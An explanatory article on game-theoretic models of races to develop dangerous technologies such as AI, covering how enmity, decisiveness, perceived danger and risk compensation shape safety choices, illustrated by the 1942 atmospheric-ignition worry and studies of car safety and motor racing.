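# How awareness of risk affects safety investment in technology races

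## Races in which the competitors choose how careful to be

In a technology race, several actors, usually states, companies or research teams, compete to be first with a technology that will give the winner a large advantage. If the technology is dangerous, each of them also has to decide how much care to take. Care means anything that lowers the chance of a disaster but slows development or reduces performance, such as more testing, a weaker design that the engineers understand better, or waiting. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to work out how much care the competitors will choose. Most of the recent models concern artificial intelligence (AI), but little of the mathematics is specific to AI, and the same reasoning applies to bombs or biological weapons.

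Understanding the danger may not make competitors more careful. An actor that slows down out of fear may lose the race to a rival that does not, and it may fear the rival as much as the technology. American physicists were in roughly this position in 1942.

### The fear of a burning atmosphere

In the summer of that year, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the design of nuclear bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, wondered whether the heat of an explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday home on a lake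 in Michigan. They concluded that they would need further experiments to be sure that this could not happen.

Compton also feared that summer that Germany might build the bomb first. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a memo of 22 June in which Compton wrote that, if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence reports, so he assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. The assumption suited him because he wanted the American programme to move faster.

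So Compton had to weigh one catastrophe against another. He later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind, a remark that Ord (2022) quotes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Taken literally, that is a reason to stop, but according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Oppenheimer decided that they had to press ahead and estimate the risk along the way, because German scientists were probably at work on a bomb. Stopping alone would not have ruled out the catastrophe either. As Ord points out, if Teller was right, a secret German project could set fire to the atmosphere just as well as an American one.

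Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, found through calculation that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan quotes him as saying that Teller was "very quickly convinced". A 1959 magazine article credited Compton with a figure for the odds, which Horgan gives as slightly less than one in three million and Nautilus as a limit of three in one million. Bethe rejected any such figure because he considered ignition "simply impossible".

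Ord is less comfortable, because scientists could also have made a mistake in 1942. In 1954, American weapons scientists wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as inert when they calculated the yield of a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Wiescher and Langanke note that nobody had measured the relevant fusion rates when the first bomb went off in July 1945, and that Oak Ridge National Laboratory acquired an accelerator for the purpose only in the early 1950s. The measurements then showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his co-workers had assumed.

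*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) opens with the episode and attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. That explanation fits 1942 better than 1945. By Wellerstein's account, the fear peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany stopped giving its own bomb priority. Germany had already surrendered when the test took place in July 1945.

### The parts of a race model

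To model a race like this, a theorist first names the actors, here the American and German programmes, and the prize, which was to be the only side with the bomb. Many of the Allied scientists mainly wanted to keep Germany from having the weapon alone. Models represent this motive as enmity, which measures how much worse it is for an actor if a rival wins than if it wins itself. Enmity between the United States and Nazi Germany was very high. By contrast, Stafford and colleagues suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up.

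Decisiveness, a separate factor, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A competitor that gives up a little performance for safety may lose the whole prize when decisiveness is high, but its chance of winning falls less when decisiveness is low.

A disaster can be private, harming only the actor that causes it, or shared, harming its rivals as well. An accident in a German prototype reactor set back only the German programme, and Ord counts it among the reasons that programme never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Rivals may even benefit from a private disaster. Igniting the atmosphere would have been a shared disaster, killing everyone whichever side caused it. An actor that has taken every precaution can still suffer a shared disaster through somebody else's carelessness.

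Care must also have a drawback, or every competitor would take as much of it as possible. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state can deploy a technology at once or wait until it understands the technology better. If it deploys, it can choose the most capable version its knowledge allows or a less capable but safer one. The more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Racing means putting speed or performance ahead of care, and restraint means putting care first.

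### Best responses and equilibrium

An actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Its best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given everyone else's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, in which every choice is a best response to the rest, so no actor can gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, even for the actors.

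Suppose two laboratories each choose between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each laboratory does better by racing whether the other shows restraint (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would do better if both showed restraint.

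If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, the best response to restraint becomes restraint, which yields 3 instead of 2, while the best response to racing is still racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria. Each laboratory does what it expects the other to do, and the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium they reach. The economics lecture notes *Strategic games* describe a Nash equilibrium as a stable point, and add that it does not automatically arise just because every player optimises.

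### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model safety as a matter of degree, since real competitors can be more or less careful. They designed the model for AI but note that it also fits other races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage.

Any number of teams, n, compete. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

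score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins for certain, so decisiveness is as high as it can be. After that only the winner's safety matters. With probability s the project succeeds, and with probability 1 − s it ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, and 0 in a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (Compton's remark about the Nazis implies a value below 1, though perhaps not far below.)

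A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the disaster need not be the end of the world, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would have the same effect. The winner's expected payoff is s, the winner's level of safety, and every other team's expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.

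Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under different assumptions about what the teams know of one another's capabilities. The easiest case to follow is the one in which all capabilities are public. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win, and what limits it is the temptation that its own caution creates for the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. By staying behind it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

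s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. Below that maximum, the winner's safety increases with its lead and decreases with enmity.

Suppose the leader has capability 0.7, the runner-up has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. Two sensible teams could reach this point by repeatedly undercutting each other's safety. If both start at full safety, the leader is ahead and the runner-up's expected payoff is 0.5. If the runner-up cuts its safety to just under 0.8, it wins and its expected payoff rises to almost 0.8. The leader then trims its own safety slightly to get ahead again, the runner-up responds with another cut, and the process continues until the leader's safety reaches 0.4.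 To overtake now, the runner-up would have to cut its safety below 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2, and it gets 0.2 by staying where it is. The leader's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and the runner-up's from 0.5 to 0.2.

This race has other equilibria besides 0.4. If ties go to the leader, neither competitor can gain by changing its safety alone when the leader is at 0.3 and the runner-up at 0.1. The same holds for any pair in which the leader is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the runner-up is exactly 0.2 lower. The formula gives the safest of these equilibria, which is also where the competitors end up if they start at full safety and undercut each other.

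Armstrong and colleagues average the risk of a race over all the capabilities the teams might have. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, their formula gives a 42 per cent chance of disaster. Raising enmity to 1 increases the chance to 67 per cent, as does raising the number of teams from two to five with enmity still at 0.5. Doubling μ in the original case lowers the chance to 23 per cent, because differences in capability then count for more and a team gains relatively less by skimping on safety.

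### Three things that "danger" can mean

This model has no parameter for how dangerous the technology is. The winner's chance of disaster is 1 − s, so a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. A theorist can vary the enmity, the number of teams and μ, but not the danger of the technology, and so cannot use the model to study how awareness of that danger affects safety. That would require at least one more parameter, such as a d between 0 and 1 that makes the winner's chance of disaster d × (1 − s). The original model is the special case in which d equals 1 and every team knows it.

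The omission is easy to miss because the word "danger" appears throughout this literature. Armstrong and colleagues write that additional teams and enmity increase the danger, and Bova and colleagues describe some competitions as more dangerous than others. In both papers the technology stays the same, and the danger varies with how carelessly the competitors behave.

The danger of the technology is the probability of disaster if somebody deploys it without care. Perceived danger is an actor's estimate of that probability. Equilibrium risk is the probability that the race ends in disaster once every actor has chosen its best response. In the worked example, the danger is 100 per cent and both teams perceive it correctly, but the equilibrium risk is 60 per cent because the leader takes some care.

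If Bethe was right, the danger of igniting the atmosphere in 1942 was zero. Even a 50-megaton Soviet bomb did not ignite it in 1961. The perceived danger varied from person to person. Bethe saw almost none, Teller and Oppenheimer briefly saw some, and Compton, who by Bethe's account never read the calculations, worried for years. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and got no firm answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect, though Nautilus attributes the weakness of the German effort to doubts that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. Equilibrium risk was also zero, since neither side could have ignited the atmosphere by rushing. If Teller had been right, that risk would have depended on what both programmes did, including how long each was willing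 to wait for measurements.

Risk awareness is how closely perceived danger matches the true danger. Alarm is a high perceived danger, whether or not it is accurate. In 1942, Bethe was less alarmed than his fellow physicist Compton but more aware of the risk.

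## Why a more dangerous technology can end in fewer disasters

A technology's danger affects equilibrium risk in two ways. The direct effect is that a more dangerous technology causes more disasters if everyone behaves as before. The deterrent effect is that greater danger gives every actor a stronger reason to take care, which reduces disasters. The direct effect depends on the true danger, while the deterrent effect depends on perceived danger, because actors can only respond to a danger they know about. The models below assume that every actor knows the true danger, so the same number determines both effects.

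Fully autonomous weapons are a plausible example of a technology whose dangers deter countries from deploying it. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major military powers had held back from fielding them for fear that unsupervised robots would kill civilians or accidentally escalate a crisis.

A more dangerous technology reduces total risk only if its deterrent effect outweighs the direct effect of the added danger. A frightened actor might take slightly more care and still run a higher risk than it would with a milder technology. A small game, meant only as an illustration, shows how total risk can fall.

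### A game with two rivals and two choices

Two rivals each choose Careful or Fast at the same time. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, both get 0. A winner that chose Fast causes a disaster with probability d, the danger of the technology, while a winner that chose Careful never causes one. Rivals that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one chooses Fast, it wins with probability w, which is more than a half and measures the decisiveness of speed.

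A rival's expected payoff is then

- 1 − e/2 if both are Careful
- w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − e) if it is Fast and the other Careful
- (1 − w) + w(1 − d)(1 − e) if it is Careful and the other Fast
- (1 − d)(1 − e/2) if both are Fast.

Suppose both are Careful and one considers switching to Fast. Its chance of winning would rise from 1/2 to w, and winning is worth e more than losing, so it would gain e(w − 1/2). It would also bring in a chance of disaster of w × d, where before there was none. Mutual care is an equilibrium when that cost is at least as large as the gain, or

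d ≥ e(w − 1/2)/w.

Now suppose both are Fast and one considers switching to Careful. The chance of disaster would fall only from d to w × d, because the other rival is still Fast and now wins more often. Giving up speed alone buys little safety, so it takes a greater danger to make a racer stop than to keep a careful rival from starting. Mutual racing is an equilibrium when

d ≤ e(w − 1/2)/(1 − w + e(w − 1/2)).

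The second threshold is always higher than the first. Between them, both rivals taking care is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. One rival racing while the other takes care is never an equilibrium.

With enmity of 0.6 and w of 0.8, the thresholds are 0.225 and about 0.474. The table gives a rival's expected payoff at three levels of danger.

| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
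| Both Careful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fast against a Careful rival | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Careful against a Fast rival | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Both Fast | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Equilibrium | both Fast | either | both Careful |
| Equilibrium risk | 20% | 0 or 30% | 0 |

At a danger of 0.2, Fast is the better choice for each rival whatever the other does, and the race ends in disaster 20 per cent of the time. Raising the danger to 0.6 makes Careful the better choice whatever the other does, and there are no disasters. The rivals also do better with the more dangerous technology, with an expected payoff of 0.70 each instead of 0.56. They would prefer mutual care at the lower danger too, but neither stays careful, because each can add 0.02 to its own payoff by choosing Fast against a careful opponent.

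At 0.3, the outcome depends on what each rival expects of the other. If they always reach the safer equilibrium, the risk of disaster rises with the technology's danger to 22.5 per cent and then drops to zero. If they always reach the worse one, the risk rises to 47 per cent before it drops. In both cases a very dangerous technology ends in fewer disasters than a moderately dangerous one, but in the second case the technology has to be more dangerous before the risk drops.

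Enmity raises both thresholds. They are about 0.11 and 0.31 when e is 0.3, and 0.375 and 0.6 when e is 1, so bitter rivals hold back only when the technology is more dangerous. Decisiveness has an even larger effect on the upper threshold. If w is 1, a Careful rival never beats a Fast one, so it cannot prevent a disaster by slowing down, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium however dangerous the technology is. A similar game in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, has this property because its author assumes that whoever builds alone is sure to win.

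Continuous-time models can produce the same three ranges. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. Permanent racing is an equilibrium at low and intermediate risk, and restraint is an equilibrium at intermediate and high risk. In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), however, stopping is irreversible, and a firm facing high risk prefers to stop only if its rival stops too.

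### The model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe

The small game leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which is central to Stafford and colleagues' model. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists their November 2022 working paper among its publications.

Two states compete over a series of periods. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. At the end of every period, each state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, independently of the other, so a state that is behind may catch up or overtake.

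In each period the two states simultaneously choose an implementation level, which is how capable a version of the technology they deploy. Level 0 means waiting, and no state can go above its own knowledge level. A state that deploys at its knowledge level implements fully. A state at knowledge level 2 can also implement partially by deploying the level 1 version, which it understands better. A state at knowledge level 1 has no safer version, so it must implement fully or wait. Governments face similar choices with weapons they already have. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made a quick response more certain but also increased the risk of accidental nuclear war.

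Each attempt has three possible results. It can win the race, cause a disaster or fizzle, in which case nothing happens. The chance of disaster is δ₀, the full implementation risk, if the state implements fully, and the smaller δ₁, the partial implementation risk, if it implements partially. The chance of fizzling depends on the version: σ₁ for the level 1 version and the smaller σ₂ for the level 2 version. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05, δ₁ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.2, the options look like this:

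| Knowledge and choice | Wins | Disaster | Fizzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, full implementation | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Level 2, partial implementation | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Level 1, full implementation | 30% | 20% | 50% |

If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other goes only if that attempt comes to nothing. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random. Deploying the more capable version therefore has a second benefit, because winning on the first attempt also stops the rival from causing a disaster.

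A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and deploys it with no chance of disaster or failure. The race therefore ends safely once either state reaches level 3, which makes waiting attractive.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the small game's payoffs minus 1. If the race never ends, both get −q, which is better than losing and worse than winning. Enmity, e, is below 1, so a disaster is always worse than defeat. The model therefore excludes a government that would rather see the world destroyed than see its rival win, and Stafford and colleagues call this assumption an important limit on the model's scope.

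The paper's solutions are Markov-perfect equilibria. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state of the race, here the two knowledge levels, and not on how the race got there. This rules out promises to hold back for as long as the other side does, and threats to punish it for having deployed earlier. "Perfect" means that each strategy is a best response from every possible state of the race, including states the race may never reach. The paper also excludes equilibria in which the two sides follow different rules or choose at random. An equilibrium is then one rule that both sides follow, which specifies what a side does when it leads at level 2 against level 1, when it lags at level 1 against level 2, and when both are at level 2.

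### How risk rises and then falls

In this model, the danger of the technology is δ₀, the probability of disaster when a state deploys the most capable version it can. Stafford and colleagues raise δ₀ in steps from 5 per cent to nearly 50 per cent while keeping the risk from partial implementation at 5 per cent. The fizzling probabilities are those in the table above, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period. The race starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest chance of disaster.

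They do this for enmity of 0.3 and then 0.6. With enmity of 0.3, behaviour changes when full implementation risk reaches about 17 per cent and again at about 20 per cent. The other switching points in the table, and the risks in its last column, come from solving the model with the same numbers.

| Enmity | Full implementation risk | Leader | Laggard | Both, if tied | Chance the race ends in disaster |
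|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% to about 17% | full | full | full | rises from 5% to 18% |
| 0.3 | about 17% to 20% | partial | waits | full | 9% to 10% |
| 0.3 | above about 20% | waits | waits | partial | 4% |
| 0.6 | 5% to about 31% | full | full | full | rises from 5% to 33% |
| 0.6 | about 31% to 34% | partial | waits | full | 11% to 12% |
| 0.6 | above about 34% | partial | waits | partial | 8% |

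Within each row, only the direct effect operates. When every state implements fully, the chance of a disaster is slightly higher than δ₀, because an attempt that fails without causing a disaster leaves time for another. In the middle rows, the risk rises only slowly with δ₀, because the states implement fully only if the laggard catches up. In the last row for each level of enmity, no state implements fully at any stage, so raising δ₀ does not affect the chance of a disaster.

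The deterrent effect appears between the rows. Risk falls in jumps because each state has only a few options and sticks with one until another becomes better. Take the laggard at enmity of 0.3 when δ₀ reaches 17 per cent. If it gets a shot, it wins with probability 0.33 and causes a disaster with probability 0.17. If it waits and the race goes on, its expected payoff is about −0.33. Compared with waiting, a win would improve its payoff by 0.33 and a disaster would worsen it by 0.67. The gain and the loss, each multiplied by its probability, both come to about 0.11, so just above 17 per cent the laggard would rather wait.

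The leader changes course at the same moment, though its own options have barely changed. When the laggard was about to deploy, the leader needed the most capable version to go first. Once the laggard waits, the leader can use the safer version without being overtaken immediately. Each side loses less by being cautious when the other is cautious too, and the chance of disaster halves.

When the danger reaches about 20 per cent, it also leads two tied states to switch from full to partial implementation. A tie is then less harmful to the leader, so at low enmity it is willing to let the laggard catch up. It stops implementing altogether and waits in the hope of reaching level 3 first. At enmity of 0.6, the leader is more worried about a tie and continues partial implementation.

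Higher enmity makes losing worse, so a laggard expects a lower payoff from waiting and will accept a larger chance of disaster, as will tied states. This moves the peak to the right. It also raises the peak, because the direct effect operates for longer before anyone holds back. Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never raises the minimum risk, whereas most of the model's other parameters can move risk in either direction.

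The paper's Proposition 1 formalizes the rise and fall for two states tied at level 2. If partial implementation risk is low enough and σ₁ lies in an intermediate range, there is a threshold for full implementation risk below which the minimum chance of disaster rises strictly with δ₀. At the threshold, the minimum drops to a constant and stays there. With the numbers above and enmity of 0.3, the chance of disaster from a tie rises to about 22 per cent, then drops to about 9 per cent. Stafford and colleagues prove the result only for a tie. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical computation over a wide range of parameters.

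In these examples, a very dangerous technology is safer than a moderately dangerous one, but not always safer than a mild one. When enmity is 0.3, a race over the most dangerous version in the chart ends in disaster 4 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for the least dangerous version. When enmity is 0.6, the figures are 8 per cent and 5 per cent. That 8 per cent comes entirely from partial implementation, whose risk the charts hold at 5 per cent throughout. Deterrence works so well partly because the racers can fall back on this milder version. If partial implementation became more dangerous too, the flat stretch in the charts would slope upwards until the racers gave it up as well.

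### How much depends on the assumptions

The most questionable step is that Stafford and colleagues always report the least risky equilibrium. They describe it as a best case and acknowledge that real racers may fail to coordinate on it. In their computations, the gap between the least and the most risky equilibria is widest when the temptation to trade safety for performance is in a middle range, where each state will hold back if and only if it expects the other to do so. The drop in risk near 17 per cent is therefore a drop in the lowest risk the racers can achieve, and the actual risk may be higher.

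Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, provides an independent test using a model with continuous choices instead of a few levels. Each player decides how powerful to let its technology become, up to some maximum. More power raises the chance of winning, but a disaster strikes everyone if the most powerful version exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so the most reckless player sets the risk for all. If the others have chosen the maximum, a player who holds back lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In Polborn's model, it is therefore always an equilibrium for every player to choose the maximum, however dangerous the technology is. In the small game, a careful player could prevent a disaster by winning, but here the loser's technology can still cause one.

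Polborn's condition for a more careful equilibrium does respond to danger, and an example shows what follows from it. Suppose there are two players, and that a win is as far above a loss as a disaster is below it. Power up to 1 is perfectly safe, the maximum is 3, and the contest is decisive enough that a player with 10 per cent more power wins 70 per cent of the time. Above 1, each small addition of power carries the same hazard of setting off a disaster that has not yet happened. The least risky equilibrium then behaves as follows:

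| Danger of the technology (risk at maximum power) | Power that both players choose | Equilibrium risk |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3 | 39% |
| 63% | 3 | 63% |
| 86% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 95% | 1 | 0 |

The risk in the working paper changes in jumps because players choose from a few discrete levels. With continuous choices, it still falls after its peak, but smoothly. The fall still depends on the players reaching the right equilibrium, because both could choose 3 in every row, and then the risk would equal the danger.

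Polborn gives some reasons for optimism that players will reach the safest equilibrium. It is a natural one to coordinate on in games of this type, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in the 1980s, and it is the only one that survives if the players move one after another. The second reason helps when each player can see what the other has done before committing itself, but two secret programmes, like the American and German ones in 1942, are closer to moving simultaneously.

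Stafford and colleagues also change three other assumptions. In one extension, disasters are private, meaning that they harm only the state that causes them. States then no longer need to deploy early to forestall a rival's accident, but both of the paper's propositions still hold. The working paper cites the more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military rushed from biplanes to jets. Dafoe, one of the three co-authors, makes the same point in an online comment, arguing that an actor can rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up in a tighter contest. He compares this to an auction in which even losing bidders pay.

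Researchers directly disagree about shared disasters, which strike the winner and loser of a race alike. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the harm from such a disaster cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so the size of the harm deters nobody.

In the basic model, a state that waits until it reaches level 3 is guaranteed a safe finish. Another extension removes that guarantee by making deployment at the limit of one's knowledge as risky at level 3 as at lower levels, though more likely to succeed. When one or both states have reached level 3, the chance of disaster still rises and then falls as full implementation risk increases. The pattern therefore does not depend on the prospect of a risk-free technology.

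The propositions also hold with more than two racers. The models differ on whether extra racers make a race riskier at a given level of danger. In Polborn's model, two players can be the worst case, because with more players a small increase in power is less likely to change who wins. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

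The result also implies that making a technology safer can lead to more disasters. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a related model of the trade-off between safety and performance, describes this as an edge case that needs restrictive assumptions and is very unlikely to occur in practice.

### When a capable laggard is more dangerous than a tie

A danger that deters two evenly matched states may not deter one that has fallen behind. Two states tied at level 2 can deploy the level 1 version at the partial implementation risk. A laggard that deploys an equally capable version runs the full implementation risk because it understands the technology less well. In the example that Stafford and colleagues chart, these risks are 1 per cent and 11 per cent respectively. If the laggard is desperate enough to deploy anyway, the race becomes safer when it catches up.

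Proposition 2 of the working paper gives conditions under which this happens. They involve enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, 1 − σ₁, which is the chance that an attempt with the level 1 version does not fizzle. When the product e(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys before reaching level 3 and there is no risk at all. The reason is easiest to see in a tie. If both states wait, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of −e/2. A state that deploys the level 1 version instead ends the race with probability 1 − σ₁ and so escapes that −e/2, but with probability δ₁ it ends the race in a disaster, at a cost of 1. Waiting is at least as good when

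(1 − σ₁) × e/2 ≤ δ₁,

which is the same condition. If low-tech performance is 20 per cent and partial implementation risk 1 per cent, it holds for enmity up to 0.1.

When the product of the two factors is somewhat larger, tied states begin to implement partially while a laggard still waits, so a tie is riskier than a gap. Above a higher threshold, the laggard deploys too, and a gap becomes riskier than a tie. The leader may then implement fully to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard will not deploy if it barely minds losing, even with good technology, or if its technology has almost no chance of working, however much it minds losing.

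This pattern occurs only if the full implementation risk is intermediate, low enough to tempt a desperate laggard but high enough to make tied states choose the safer version. The partial risk must also be low, and knowledge must advance either slowly or quickly. If the full and partial risks are both high enough, neither tied states nor a laggard will deploy before reaching level 3, however great their enmity.

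## What happens when the technology becomes safer

Danger can frighten actors into taking care, so a safer technology can lead them to stop. In the small game, both rivals stop taking care when the danger falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Economists call this risk compensation, taking more risk because a technology has become safer or seems to have. A safety improvement still has its direct effect, but it weakens the deterrent effect, and the added risk-taking may cancel part or all of the improvement or leave the overall risk higher than before.

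Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will pay for the damage. Car insurance shifts the cost of a crash to the insurer without making crashes less likely or less severe. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied US states from 1970 to 1998 and found that insurance increased traffic deaths.

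Risk compensation also differs from crowding out, in which an actor does less safety work because others have already done some. Trammell (2024) separates the two in *Notes on risk compensation*. Crowding out occurs, for example, when a company drops its own tests because a university has published better ones. If the company instead keeps its tests and releases a more powerful product, that is risk compensation.

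### Drivers and racing drivers

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several safety features compulsory in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windshield, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without these devices.

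Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that regulation had not reduced deaths. The engineering studies left out the safety that buyers would have demanded anyway and the way drivers respond to safer cars. According to Peltzman, these two factors together cancelled the benefit almost completely. The data suggested that regulation had saved some people inside cars at the expense of more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate the death rate without seat belts so that they could measure the benefit, but the assistant could not find any benefit.

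Other researchers did find a safety benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation by drivers, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

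National accident statistics make it hard to tell whether people drive more recklessly in safer cars, because roads, laws and weather vary so much. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that they could watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars changed. The drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Total injuries still fell because this response was too small to cancel the benefit, according to the conclusion quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

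Two further studies of motor racing found larger drawbacks. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and more risk to spectators and pit crews, who lacked the drivers' protection. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One's safety changes between 1963 and 1973 had, on average, no effect on driver casualties. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made crashes more survivable.

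The later estimates suggest that drivers on ordinary roads offset only part of the safety gain, or none of it. The effect is easier to see on a racetrack. Trammell cautions against concluding from the road studies that the effect doesn't exist. Drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer, and a study conducted before then would miss their response. And few people doubt that drivers would be more careful if a metal spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chest.

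### One actor with nobody to race

Trammell's own model has a single actor. In the example this is an AI laboratory, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that. Other people first do an amount of safety work S. The laboratory sees S and chooses a capability C, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely it deploys that system. The laboratory does no safety work itself, so other people's safety work can't crowd out its own.

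The system either causes a catastrophe, worth 0 to the laboratory, or works safely, worth C + k. Here k is the value of life without the technology, compared with the catastrophe. Capability has no natural unit, so Trammell defines one unit as whatever raises the laboratory's payoff by 1. Zero capability means the most that anyone can deploy at no risk. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and rises with safety work. The laboratory therefore maximises

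exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

A little more capability raises the payoff from success by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The laboratory stops where the two are equal:

C + k = S, or C = S − k.

If S is smaller than k, even the first step is not worth the risk, and the laboratory stays at C = 0. Otherwise the probability of survival is exp(−(S − k)/S), or

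exp(−(1 − k/S)),

which falls as S rises, provided that k is positive. More safety work makes the catastrophe more likely.

To see why, suppose k = 1 and safety work, S, doubles from 2 to 4. If the laboratory kept its capability, C, at 1, survival would rise from 61 to 78 per cent. But C + k has to double along with S. Since k is fixed, C has to more than double, from 1 to 3, and survival falls to 47 per cent.

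With k = 0, meaning that life without the technology is as bad as the catastrophe, capability exactly doubles and survival stays at 37 per cent whatever anyone does about safety. Safety work helps only if k is negative. The 37 per cent figure depends on the survival formula, but the pattern is less sensitive to it. In a reply to a reader, Trammell tries 1 − C²/S instead, and the probability of survival stays at two thirds when k = 0. When k = 1, it falls towards two thirds as safety work increases.

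These results assume that capability has no upper limit, which Trammell considers unrealistic, so he adds a cap. The table uses k = 1 and a cap of 4. Its second column gives the technology's danger, defined here as the probability of disaster when capability is at the cap.

| Safety work S | Danger at C = 4 | C without a cap | Survival without a cap | C with a cap of 4 | Survival with a cap of 4 |
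|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 55% | 4 | 45% | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 33% | 9 | 41% | 4 | 67% |
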